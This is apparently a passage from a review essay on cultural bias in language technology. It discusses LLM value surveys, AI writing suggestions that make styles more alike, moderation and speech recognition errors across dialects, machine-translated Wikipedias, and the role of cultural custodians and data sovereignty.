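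**Stability** means that a model's answers don't depend on trivial features of the survey. Khan and colleagues took 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The layout of a questionnaire could therefore affect which country a model seemed to resemble.

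They also had models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences between some of these values shifted when they had to explain their choice, or when the prompt cast them as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

**Extrapolability** means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. To test this, the researchers grouped 65 countries by six dimensions of culture, such as individualism, and then by fewer. They did this with human answers and with answers from models playing people from those countries. Groups based on only one or two dimensions resembled the six-dimension groups little more than by chance. This was also true of the human answers, so the finding is a reason to avoid judging any culture by a few questions, a caution that applies to Tao and colleagues'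 use of only ten.

**Steerability** means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. Khan and colleagues tried this for 15 countries. The average distance between models' answers and human ones was 6.14 times the distance between one country's answers and another's with a simple prompt, and 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. By this measure, Turkish answers would be a better guide to Jordanian opinion than those of a model prompted to answer as a Jordanian. The comparison probably exaggerates the failure, because national averages lie close together and even a real Jordanian's answers would be some distance from them. But it suggests that GPT-4o's close match with Jordan on Tao and colleagues' map would not extend to 180 questions.

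Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The original experiment forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time. They conclude that current surveys are often unreliable, but not that they are invalid in principle.

### Noise and a shared skew

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of the variation in answers is noise. They gave Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models, most of them small, and asked everything in English. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

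NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread:

- σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when researchers repeat the same prompt.
- σ_prompt is the spread of its answers across 30 wordings of the prompt, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
- σ_culture is the spread of the different models' average answers to the question.

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

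Suppose the people of a country rate the acceptability of divorce at 3 out of 10 on average. Half of the models average 8 and the other half average 9, so σ_culture is 0.5. One model's answers have a spread of 0.2 when the prompt stays the same and 0.4 when the wording changes. Its ratio is (0.2 + 0.4) / 0.5, or 1.2. A survey could not reliably show whether this model is more or less accepting of divorce than the others.

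The real ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. For GPT-4o, it exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B, the most affected model, by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. One Chinese model never moved by more than 0.11. Still, the method is far too imprecise to support a statement such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland."

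This objection doesn't undermine the broader finding of a Western skew. In the divorce example, every model is at least five points from the country's average, which is much more than the noise. The ratio doesn't measure that distance because it compares models only with each other. If half of the models averaged 3 instead of 8, σ_culture would rise to 3 and the ratio would fall to 0.2, with the same noise. The more alike the models are, the higher the ratio, so a skew they all share would tend to raise it.

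Nguyen and Ahmad also chose a strict formula. They add the two kinds of noise, while the usual method for independent sources of error is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, the usual method would reduce the ratio from 1.2 to about 0.9, and the model would pass.

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four from China, fell in its self-expressive half. Random noise would be unlikely to put all ten on the same side. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expressive and secular values.

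A flaw in the survey could still affect every model in the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the skew reflects the ten English questions more than the training data. Haslett and colleagues found a similar skew with different questions and with prompts in Chinese, which suggests that it does not come only from those questions or from English. But they too asked models to pick a number on a scale, so the skew is well supported for questionnaires and less certain for ordinary conversations.

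Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models because of refusals. One refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and the other, which its developers had adapted to Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Countries differ sharply on these subjects, so the missing answers might have changed the results.

### Whether a value skew limits capability

A person's country explains only part of what they value, so developers should not treat the distance between a model and a country as an error to reduce to zero. On Haslett and colleagues' moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. In the gun poll that Johnson and colleagues cite, 81% of Republicans but 21% of Democrats prioritized gun rights. A model that matched the national average would misjudge many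 people. For example, someone who asks for advice about an arranged marriage may be asking because they disagree with those around them.

A skew in values is also different from a lack of ability. An American diplomat can know a great deal about Jordanian values without sharing them, and a model can describe views that it does not express by default. GPT-5.4 came closer to each country's answers when asked to predict them, so its default answers understated what it had learned. Some of its remaining errors, such as those on trust in institutions, may come from missing knowledge. None of this suggests a limit in principle on what models can learn, because value surveys record people's views in words and numbers that developers can use as training data.

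More capable models may not remove the skew either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can communicate well in a language without representing the values of its speakers. Haslett and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models from Chinese companies still answered more like Americans when the questions were in Chinese.

The skew limits a model's capability when it causes errors in a task that has a right answer. A summary of a gun law that argues against the law, or a translation that softens the author's religious views, is bad by anyone's standards. Johnson and colleagues' experiment is therefore more relevant to Smart and colleagues' claim than the larger surveys that followed, despite its age and hand-picked texts. Researchers could repeat it on current models with randomly chosen texts from many countries, including the United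 States, and have readers from each country judge the summaries.

When a task has no right answer, the skew may still be a fault, because a model that presents one society's views on marriage as neutral advice could influence millions of people elsewhere. But a model that adopts local opinion could also do harm, for example to a gay teenager who asks for help in a country where most people think homosexuality is never justifiable. A company whose model perfectly predicted every country's survey answers would still have to decide what the model should tell that teenager.

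## Studies of language systems in use

Questionnaires don't show whether a model's faults affect anyone, because few people use a model for tasks like rating divorce on a scale of one to ten. Studies of people who write, post and speak through language systems come closer to showing this. They can also reveal benefits, since a system that makes some mistakes may still save its users time.

### Writing with suggestions

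Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through a website that pays research participants. Each person wrote four short texts in English, one each on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 participants to receive GPT-4o's suggestions, which appeared in grey after the cursor, up to ten words at a time. The others wrote unaided.

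| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, unaided | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 53% | 42% |

Both groups saved a lot of time. The Indians saved slightly more, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

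Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more, because they divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. That measure is misleading. Suppose two people write 0.3 words per second unaided, and each suggestion adds 0.05. Someone who accepts two suggestions reaches 0.4, or 0.2 per suggestion. Someone who accepts five reaches 0.55, or 0.11 per suggestion. Each suggestion helped both writers equally, but the second writer seems to have gained about half as much per suggestion. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

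The evidence that suggestions changed Indian writing is stronger. The researchers used software that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content and wording have similar lists. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with suggestions, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unaided American ones more than they moved American texts towards unaided Indian ones, though both effects were small.

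The leave requests became particularly hard to tell apart by country. A classifier identified the writer's country for 83% of the emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right about 55% of the time. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the change, since suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' grammatical errors.

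Some assisted Indian writers also gave less local detail. One unassisted account of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and decorating the house with earthen lamps. An assisted account also mentioned lamps, but focused on family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". There is little evidence that assistance changed what people chose to write about. Christmas was the first festival GPT-4o suggested, but 14% of the assisted Indians wrote about it, compared with 13% of the unassisted ones.

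Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the preceding text established an Indian context. Its initial suggestions of pizza, sushi and Christmas therefore largely reflected a failure to use information it had learned. The vaguer descriptions of Diwali are harder to explain, because the model may have learned the details but defaulted to a safe, general phrase.

The result from the similarity scores looks more certain than it is because the researchers treated thousands of text pairs as independent. They compared every Indian text with every American one on the same topic, so each text appeared in dozens of pairs. Text length is a smaller worry. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) show that some embedding methods register changes in length as changes in content, but they rate the risk as low for the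 kind of embedding and one-off comparison used here. The texts were also of similar length.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of authors' native languages are weaker in research abstracts written after large language models arrived than in earlier ones. The timing alone does not show that the models caused the change. When the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, the traces faded more than they had between the two periods, which shows that models can have this effect. That test overstates the effect of normal use, since few people have a model rewrite everything. Losing these traces is not always harmful, because an author writing in a second language may want to remove them.

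### Email drafts from newer models

Two later experiments build on the Indian and American study without fully repeating it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted that study's design for 149 people. Indians again relied on suggestions more than Americans did. Showing participants a chart of values attributed to the AI reduced their reliance by an average of 20%. Because everyone had an AI assistant, the experiment could not retest whether assistance makes Indian writing more American.

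In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who wrote in their own languages. Each person wrote three awkward emails to a supervisor: one unaided, one with a direct draft available and one with an indirect draft available. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one scenario, the writer needs leave at short notice for a friend's wedding. The indirect draft contains five apologies and the direct draft contains none.

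The researchers counted expressions of politeness and indirectness per 100 words. Unaided Japanese emails had significantly more of them than unaided American emails. The table gives the average change from each group's unaided emails.

| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people barely edited the drafts. On average, 87–95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, depending on the group and the draft, so most emails ended up close to the draft's style. Writers who started further from that style had to move further to reach it.

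The experiment also exaggerates what would happen in an ordinary office. For each scenario, the researchers picked the most direct and the most indirect of six drafts, to make any effect easier to detect. Across all the drafts, those prompted in Japanese averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for those prompted in English. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore tend to get a more suitable draft than the direct ones in the experiment.

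Both writing experiments show that assistance changes what people write, but neither shows that the change hurts them. No supervisor read the Japanese emails, and some supervisors might have welcomed fewer apologies. Researchers could test this more fairly by sending assisted and unaided emails to real managers in each country and asking how they would respond.

### Content moderation in four languages

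Users have less control over a moderation system that removes their posts than over a writing suggestion, which they can ignore. From late 2023, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compare the four cases. The team interviewed users, moderators, activists and company representatives, held focus groups, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

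Some errors came from missing context. Companies often had moderators from one country review posts from across a region, including posts in dialects they did not speak. The same word can mean different things in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, so a moderator from one of these countries may misread a post from another. Some moderators also reviewed English posts from around the world without knowing the places the posts concerned. Companies could have assigned these posts to people who knew the local usage, who might have avoided the mistakes.

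Working conditions also contributed to moderation errors. Elswah and colleagues describe moderators who were overworked, underpaid and exposed to disturbing material for long hours with few breaks. A tired moderator can misjudge a post even in their own dialect. Because moderators often faced both fatigue and unfamiliar language, the interviews cannot show how many errors each caused.

A shortage of suitable data plays a larger part in automated moderation. Thakur's *New CDT research report* links inaccurate moderation of Maghrebi Arabic to inadequate training datasets and a lack of diversity in NLP teams. But the shortage results partly from companies' choices. Local researchers had already collected data in particular dialects, often with students and friends as annotators, and many felt that companies ignored their work. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), based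 on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in the same four languages, also points to causes beyond scarce data.

Closer attention to local culture does not always give users more freedom. Elswah and colleagues contrast companies that apply one set of rules worldwide with TikTok, which adapts some rules to each region. Uniform rules don't account for local meanings, but they make it harder for governments to interfere. Regional rules can restrict people who want to challenge local norms that violate their rights. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators to content in their native language. Its users seemed satisfied, though a much larger platform might struggle to assign moderators this way.

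In Quechua, the problem was often that platforms did not moderate posts at all. Some users posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because the platforms were less likely to remove their posts. This let them speak more freely, but abusive posts would also be more likely to stay up.

The CDT study is good evidence that people experience moderation as unfair and change their behaviour in response. Users in several regions altered spellings or replaced words with emojis to evade automated filters. The study is much weaker evidence of how often moderation decisions are wrong, because people who lose a post rarely know whether software or a person removed it, or whether it broke a rule. Tamil and Quechua users often suspected that companies wanted to silence them, but a badly trained classifier could have removed the same posts.

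Companies could settle much of this by releasing a sample of moderation decisions for local speakers to review. Comparing the decisions of moderators who knew the dialect with those of equally rested moderators who did not would show how much the missing context mattered.

### Speech recognition and dialect

Speech recognition converts speech into text, and its accuracy is easier to measure. The usual measure is the word error rate:

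WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong word, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the person said.

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, cite a system with an error rate of 5% for Standard American English and 35% for African American Language, a variety spoken by many Black Americans. At those rates, a transcript of a patient's 200-word description of symptoms would contain 10 errors if the patient spoke Standard American English and 70 if they spoke African American Language. Cunningham and colleagues took the figures from earlier research and ran no audit themselves, so the gap may be different in current systems.

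They also argue that the measure can miss serious harm because it counts every error equally, so dropping "the" counts as much as dropping "not". Yoruba uses high, mid and low tones to distinguish words, so a transcript can have nearly all the right letters and still lose the meaning. Cunningham and colleagues recommend counting tone errors separately and asking speakers which mistakes matter. An error rate can also overstate the problem, for instance when it counts a legitimate local spelling as a mistake because it differs from the reference transcript.

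A large accuracy gap between dialects shows that a system serves one group worse, but is not enough to identify the cause. The developers may have had too few recordings of African American speech, or the part of the system that predicts likely word sequences may have learned mostly from standard written English and so "corrected" grammar that was rare in its training data. To separate these causes, researchers could have speakers of both varieties read the same sentences aloud. If the gap persisted, pronunciation would be the more likely cause, whereas if it disappeared, the cause was probably grammar and vocabulary.

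More recordings would help in either case, but they would not fix every problem that Cunningham and colleagues describe. These problems include rules that remove honorifics and politeness markers as noise. A system with such a rule would lose information about who is speaking to whom, even if it recognised every word correctly. This is close to what Smart and colleagues mean by ignoring culture, and a speaker of the language could point it out before any testing.

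High error rates can also shut people out of useful services. In Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo says that AI could help with diagnosis and other medical questions, but only for people whose language it handles. By that reasoning, withholding a system until it meets an ideal standard also has drawbacks, particularly where doctors are scarce. A tool with a 35% error rate might be dangerous for recording a prescription but still useful for finding the right clinic.

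### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Errors can also spread from one system's output into the next system's training data. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review described this risk in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The process has four steps:

1. People use machine translation to write Wikipedia articles in a language they don't speak, and few speakers are available to correct them.
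2. Developers collect the articles as training text. For languages with few speakers, Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source online.
3. Models trained on the articles learn their mistakes and translate into the language less well.
4. More people publish the output of those models, and the process repeats.

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and began by deleting almost everything, according to a magazine report. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, and one article gave Canada a population of 41. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40–60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences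 contained machine-translated passages.

The second step is likely wherever developers train on Wikipedia without checking its smaller editions. If Wikipedia supplied 60% of the text available in a language, and half of that were uncorrected machine translation, then machine output would make up 30% of the training text. The same number of bad articles in English would be a tiny share of the total.

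The third step is plausible, but the reports do not measure it. A model may translate Greenlandic badly because of these articles, or because it has so little good Greenlandic to learn from. Researchers could test this by training one model on everything available and another on the same collection without the machine-translated pages. Removing those pages also shrinks the collection, so they should test a third model trained on an equal amount of text written by speakers.

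If the errors do carry over, collecting more text could make a model worse. A record of who wrote each article, and how, would help developers decide what to leave out, but training data usually lacks this context. Developers would need a reliable way to tell a speaker's sentence from a machine's, but not a deep theory of culture.

Machine translation can still be useful when a speaker checks it. Koyejo calls it a good way to get started in languages with little data, although he found that translated Vietnamese tests often used phrases that made sense word by word but sounded unnatural. Translations into larger languages and those by paid contributors also need checking. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted several paid contributors after finding that their AI translations had introduced errors.

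Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia edition over two decades, so there were hardly any speakers to check the articles. Wikipedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the edition, citing machine-generated nonsense that could misrepresent the language. A better translation system would have produced fewer absurd articles, but the edition would still have lacked the community of editors it needed.

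## Proposals for giving cultural custodians a role

Smart and colleagues advise technologists to work with "cultural custodians or other experts" but define neither term. They could mean people who can correct mistakes or people who can give permission. A few more Greenlandic speakers could have corrected the articles in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but fluency alone doesn't give anyone the authority to decide whether outsiders should publish in a language at all, or train a model on it.

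### Who counts as a custodian

"Custodian" already has a meaning in discussions of traditional knowledge. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses it for communities, individuals and other entities that maintain, use and develop such knowledge under customary law. A custodian in this sense is responsible for seeing that people use the knowledge in keeping with the community's values, but does not own it. *Traditional custodian*, a glossary entry from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), specifies that an individual custodian must have a group's recognition.

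Recognising cultural custodians matters in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities picked one person to take health advice to Yolŋu communities in the far north. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, quotes a statement by Yolŋu people who objected that this bypassed their elders. They wanted to work out among themselves what the message should be and who should share it. A better translation would not have resolved this objection, nor would it have fixed the advice to "stand apart from each other", which made little sense in overcrowded houses.

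Several kinds of people and institutions could be custodians:

| Possible custodian | Why a community might recognise them | What a partnership would require |
|---|---|---|
| Elders | Custom makes them responsible for certain knowledge | Following local rules on who may speak about what |
| Language authorities | They have a mandate from a community or government | A formal agreement, and a check on whom the authority answers to |
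| Archives | They look after recordings and documents | Consent from the communities concerned, as well as from the archive |
| Translators | They know where ideas do not carry over between cultures | Time to explain a text, and approval for sensitive material |
| Teachers | They pass on the language every day | Paid time, and tools that suit their lessons |

None of these people qualifies automatically, since even an archive that preserves a language may lack its speakers' trust. In *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager, Mager and colleagues surveyed 22 activists, teachers and leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas. One respondent distrusted academic institutions because their community had trouble getting access to recordings held by academics and libraries.

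If "other experts" includes academics, a company could follow Smart and colleagues' advice by hiring an anthropologist, who may explain a custom well but cannot approve its use on the community's behalf. If any native speaker counts, companies that pay speakers to label data already comply. Under a stricter reading, a company would need an agreement with people whom the community recognises, and would have to be willing to accept their refusal. Smart and colleagues' stated purpose, "more understanding", fits the looser readings, but their recommendations on autonomy and data governance need the stricter one.

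### The twelve recommendations

Smart and colleagues make twelve recommendations under five headings, and no recommendation mentions custodians. The last column gives an assessment of whether following each one could improve a model.

| Heading | What developers should do | Could it improve a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Human and linguistic rights | 1. Respect a community's decision on whether it needs a language model | No, and it may mean building none |
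| Community-centred research | 2. Collect data with local people as partners | Yes, through better data |
| | 3. Find out what technology people need | It could make a product more useful |
| | 4. Support existing community projects | Perhaps, if the projects share data |
| | 5. Write bias and safety tests with local people | Yes, by finding faults that outsiders miss |
| Relational ethics | 6. Consider possible harms before collecting data | Not directly |
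| | 7. Study local power relations | Not directly |
| | 8. Account for differences within a community, using qualitative methods | Yes, by including more kinds of speaker |
| | 9. Make sure the community gains from data collection | Not directly |
| Sovereignty and control | 10. Transfer the technology to people in the Global South, with a say over annotators | Perhaps, if they know the languages better |
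| | 11. Settle who owns the data and who makes decisions about it | No, and it may restrict the data |
| Cultural interpretation | 12. Spend the time and money needed to represent a language accurately | Yes |

Recommendations 1, 6, 7, 9 and 11 mainly concern justice, and they would still apply if a model already handled the language perfectly. Recommendation 3 could lead a developer to work on something other than language models. Smart and colleagues point out that a community may need affordable internet access or support for its special characters more than the latest chatbot.

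Developers are meant to adopt all twelve recommendations together, but they can conflict. For example, if a community keeps control of its data, a developer may not have enough text to represent the language accurately.

### From source of data to owner

The word "partner" can describe very different amounts of power. The following table uses the example of a company that wants a model to handle Oshiwambo farewells. The custodian's power increases with each row.

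| Role | What the custodian does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Records people saying goodbye | Everything that happens to the recordings |
| Annotator | Marks which phrases are farewells | Which labels exist and what they are for |
| Evaluator | Reports that the test should accept all five farewells | Whether to change the test |
| Co-designer | Helps choose between a chatbot and a tool for learners | Funding and final approval |
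| Owner with a veto | Sets the terms of use and can stop the release | Whether to accept those terms |

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scale, from consulting people to letting them own the process. It reviews 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. People could shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but the system's purpose in only eight. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. None let people decide against using AI, though a project that ended that way might never have produced a paper about an AI system.

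*Voices in the Loop* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It maps 131 participatory AI projects and finds that people helped to define the problem in 85 and took part in governance in 72. But they took part in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine. The map includes 39 community-led projects, which probably explains much of the difference from Delgado and colleagues' results. Both studies cover AI in general, so the proportions may be different for language technology.

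Giving custodians more power does not necessarily improve a model. An evaluator without a veto might correct hundreds of mistakes, while an owner might care mainly about who profits. The strongest technical case for co-design is that some mistakes are hard to correct later. Cunningham and colleagues want communities to define what counts as correct before developers turn those definitions into labels and scores. Oshiwambo speakers could then prevent a test from accepting only one farewell, rather than explain afterwards why a good model failed it.

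Cunningham and colleagues also want communities to be able to withdraw their recordings. This is simple before training, but deleting a recording afterwards does not remove its influence on the model's parameters. An agreement should therefore specify whether the developer must retrain the model after a withdrawal.

Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, identify five layers at which culture can enter development:

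- the technical core, including the model's architecture and training methods;
- the knowledge in the data, which depends on whose language developers collect;
- the surrounding norms, from everyday manners to law;
- the economy behind the system, including who does the work and who profits;
- the settings in which people use it.

They argue that NLP research on culture mostly deals with data and output, and leaves questions of power and governance unresolved. One of their technical examples is the Universal Knowledge Core, a database that Giunchiglia helped develop. It links words in each language to shared concepts instead of translating everything through English. The Kunwinjku word *durkmiri* could have its own concept there, separate from "work". But someone would have to explain what the concept covers and decide whether outsiders may record it, and a custodian is better placed than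 a programmer to do both.

The five layers are a useful checklist because they show how little a company changes if it only hires more annotators. However, Koch and Giunchiglia chose their examples to illustrate the layers and did not measure which changes improve a system most.

### Whose aims come first

A co-designer may still join a project only after a company has decided what to build. Bird argues that developers should first ask what a community wants to do with its language, and then whether technology can help. In Bird's 2024 paper, an African scholar imagines a translation app that would let a friend in Switzerland learn family recipes from her grandmother in Nigeria. The app would have to choose among more than 20 dialects of Yoruba, translate the names of ingredients that have no English equivalent, and interpret remarks that only the family understands. The friend already knows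 some Yoruba and wants to learn more, so Bird suggests a tool that supports their conversation and helps her learn instead of translating for them.

This approach would also change how researchers judge success. A translation system could score well on a test and still fail the friend if she stopped learning Yoruba, while a learning tool could help her even if it translated badly.

Communities disagree about machine translation. Bird's 2022 paper quotes a researcher in Canada who found little interest in it among the Indigenous communities his team had consulted, apart from the Inuit. These communities generally preferred tools for learning and using their languages. By contrast, a strong majority of the people Mager and colleagues surveyed thought machine translation would benefit their language, and some hoped to use it in hospitals and government offices.

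The survey reached people online, through social media, project websites and personal contacts, so it may have attracted those who already liked technology. The communities may also differ in how much they need translation. Quechua, one of the surveyed languages, has millions of speakers, many of whom deal with officials who don't speak it. People in Kabulwarnamyo use English or another contact language with outsiders and may have less use for a translator. Both results support asking each community first rather than assuming that Indigenous people in general reject translation.

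Researchers who work with communities tend to agree with Smart and colleagues. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, interviewed 17 researchers on language technology projects with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. All of them stressed that projects must start with a community need. Several recommended storing data in a lasting archive that the community can use, because apps and websites soon disappear. The interviews are weaker evidence of what communities want, because most interviewees were not Indigenous. They are also not fully independent support for Smart and colleagues, because Hutchinson co-wrote both papers.

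### Data sovereignty and the right to refuse

Data sovereignty is a community's right to decide how others collect and use data about it, including its language. The best-known guidelines are the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance drew up in 2019. *IKTRACE* (2026) lists them as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They go further than privacy law usually does because they protect groups as well as individuals. For example, a speaker may be happy to publish a ceremonial song that the community's rules do not allow them to share.

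Data sovereignty can conflict with open data. Koch and Giunchiglia note that international organisations promote open data as a way to include more languages, but anyone can then exploit the data, as with the datasets of Masakhane, a network of African NLP researchers. A community can instead set conditions for using its data, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done with its own licence. Mager and colleagues found no agreement on who should own language data: 29% of responses favoured the community, 21% the speakers who took part and 17% the outside researchers.

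A right to control data must include the right to refuse. Suppose a company's model covers only 99 of the 100 languages on its list because the speakers of the last one refused to take part. Counting the missing language as a failure would assume that its speakers want a model.

Communities may have good reasons to limit language technology. Some of Mager and colleagues' respondents said that speaking their own language kept conversations private, and some communities rely on it to keep the decisions of their assemblies from outsiders. An accurate translation system would remove that protection, so a better model could do more harm. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a community may also prefer a speech recognition system not to recognise some speech, for reasons of privacy or custom. Bird kept the Kunwinjku tour recordings private and allowed their use only in the community, because that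 was the only way to be sure how people would use them. Without that certainty, the guides could not have given informed consent.

Refusal also has drawbacks, and they may affect people who had no part in the decision. A speaker who has moved to a city might want a translator for a hospital visit. One of Mager and colleagues' respondents said that nobody has the right to restrict the spread of a language, and 77% reported that their communities had no restrictions on sharing it with outsiders. A community's claim is strongest for secret or sacred knowledge and for recordings it made itself, and much weaker when it tries to stop a member from using the language with a machine.

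A community's refusal also may not stop a company from training a model on its language. For many minority languages, the largest available text is a translation of the Bible, which a company could use without asking anyone. The resulting model might translate poorly and sound like scripture. Mager and colleagues recommend against using the Bible without a close relationship with the community, partly because colonisers used religious translation to change Indigenous cultures. A refusal is effective only if the company cooperates or there is a law that a court will enforce.

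### Whom custodians might leave out

Custodians may not speak for dissenters, women or the young. Seven of the eight people who guided Bird around Kabulwarnamyo, for example, were men. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) note in *Power to the People?* that British colonial rulers in Africa governed through local chiefs and used this to claim legitimacy. They also warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. A company that consults only elders could strengthen whoever is already in charge.

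One remedy is to give different people different roles. Elders might decide who may hear a ceremonial song, while young women judge a model's advice on contraception. If the elders objected to the advice, their authority over the song would not entitle them to decide what a patient may learn about her own health. Smart and colleagues make recommendations about power relations and differences within communities that lend some support to this approach, but they don't say who should prevail in a dispute.

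Young people can also be custodians. *REConnect* (2025) describes a language game that a project team designed with elders, teachers and pupils in Tuktoyaktuk, in the Canadian Arctic. Pupils play it in Inuvialuktun, the local Inuit language, and add their own stories and photographs. The paper credits much of the game's success in classrooms to giving young people this role.

Mager and colleagues point out that some communities have no central authority to ask. A developer may then need agreements with several groups, and should not just choose the group most likely to say yes.

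### Consultation for show

A company can consult people and then ignore them. Birhane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations present weak or predetermined exercises as participation. An industry researcher admitted to Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which discusses Smart and colleagues' paper among other industry work, argues that promises to preserve languages can disguise the exploitation of the people who label the data.

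Better records would make it easier to detect consultation that changes nothing. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that links people's contributions to changes in the system. The ledger would also show whether a contributor belongs to the affected group or speaks on its behalf. If a company's ledger listed 200 comments and no changes, for example, that would suggest the project was not a partnership.

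A contract that lets custodians stop a release would protect them better than a ledger, which only records influence, at least if they can afford to enforce the contract. Birhane and colleagues add that consultation by private companies cannot replace democratic government, so some decisions, such as whether police may use a speech recogniser, belong to legislatures.

### Change, cost and better models

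Experts can also freeze a culture by recording one version as correct. Bird reports that introducing a standard spelling for Kunwinjku made some speakers less confident, because they now knew there was a correct way that they hadn't learned. A model that accepted only the standard could have the same effect on many more people. One of Mager and colleagues' respondents feared that translation software would lead experts to standardise a language with many variants.

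Developers who work without custodians still face this problem, because old web pages also show a culture as it was at one time. Custodians could label material with its date and place, keep variants side by side and review them regularly. Koch and Giunchiglia consider change over time perhaps the most critical difficulty, because tracking it creates never-ending costs.

Even without such reviews, covering the world's roughly 7,000 languages would take 42,000 person-years if each partnership needed two full-time staff for three years. Bird thinks that speech recognition and machine translation should concentrate on the 500 or so institutional languages, including their regional varieties. Covering those languages would take 3,000 person-years on the same assumption. For the mainly oral languages, Bird prefers local projects, which need not all involve a language model.

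Some of Cooper and colleagues' interviewees suggest building a tool with one community and then offering others a "digital shell", a template they can adapt. The software would then cost less, but building trust would still take years. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an argument that expanding participation would take investment comparable to what allowed commercial AI to grow. Funding also cannot increase the number of elders. *Not always about you* (2022) asks researchers to respect elders' schedules and, where possible, to train young community members to document their language.

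Finally, better general models could plausibly make custodians unnecessary for part of their work, since developers can get a model to use more of what it has learned without asking an elder for further facts. Some researchers even use language models to simulate the people they would otherwise consult, a practice that Delgado and colleagues question. Khan and colleagues found that models prompted to answer as people from a given country often misrepresented that country's actual opinions, which is a reason for caution.

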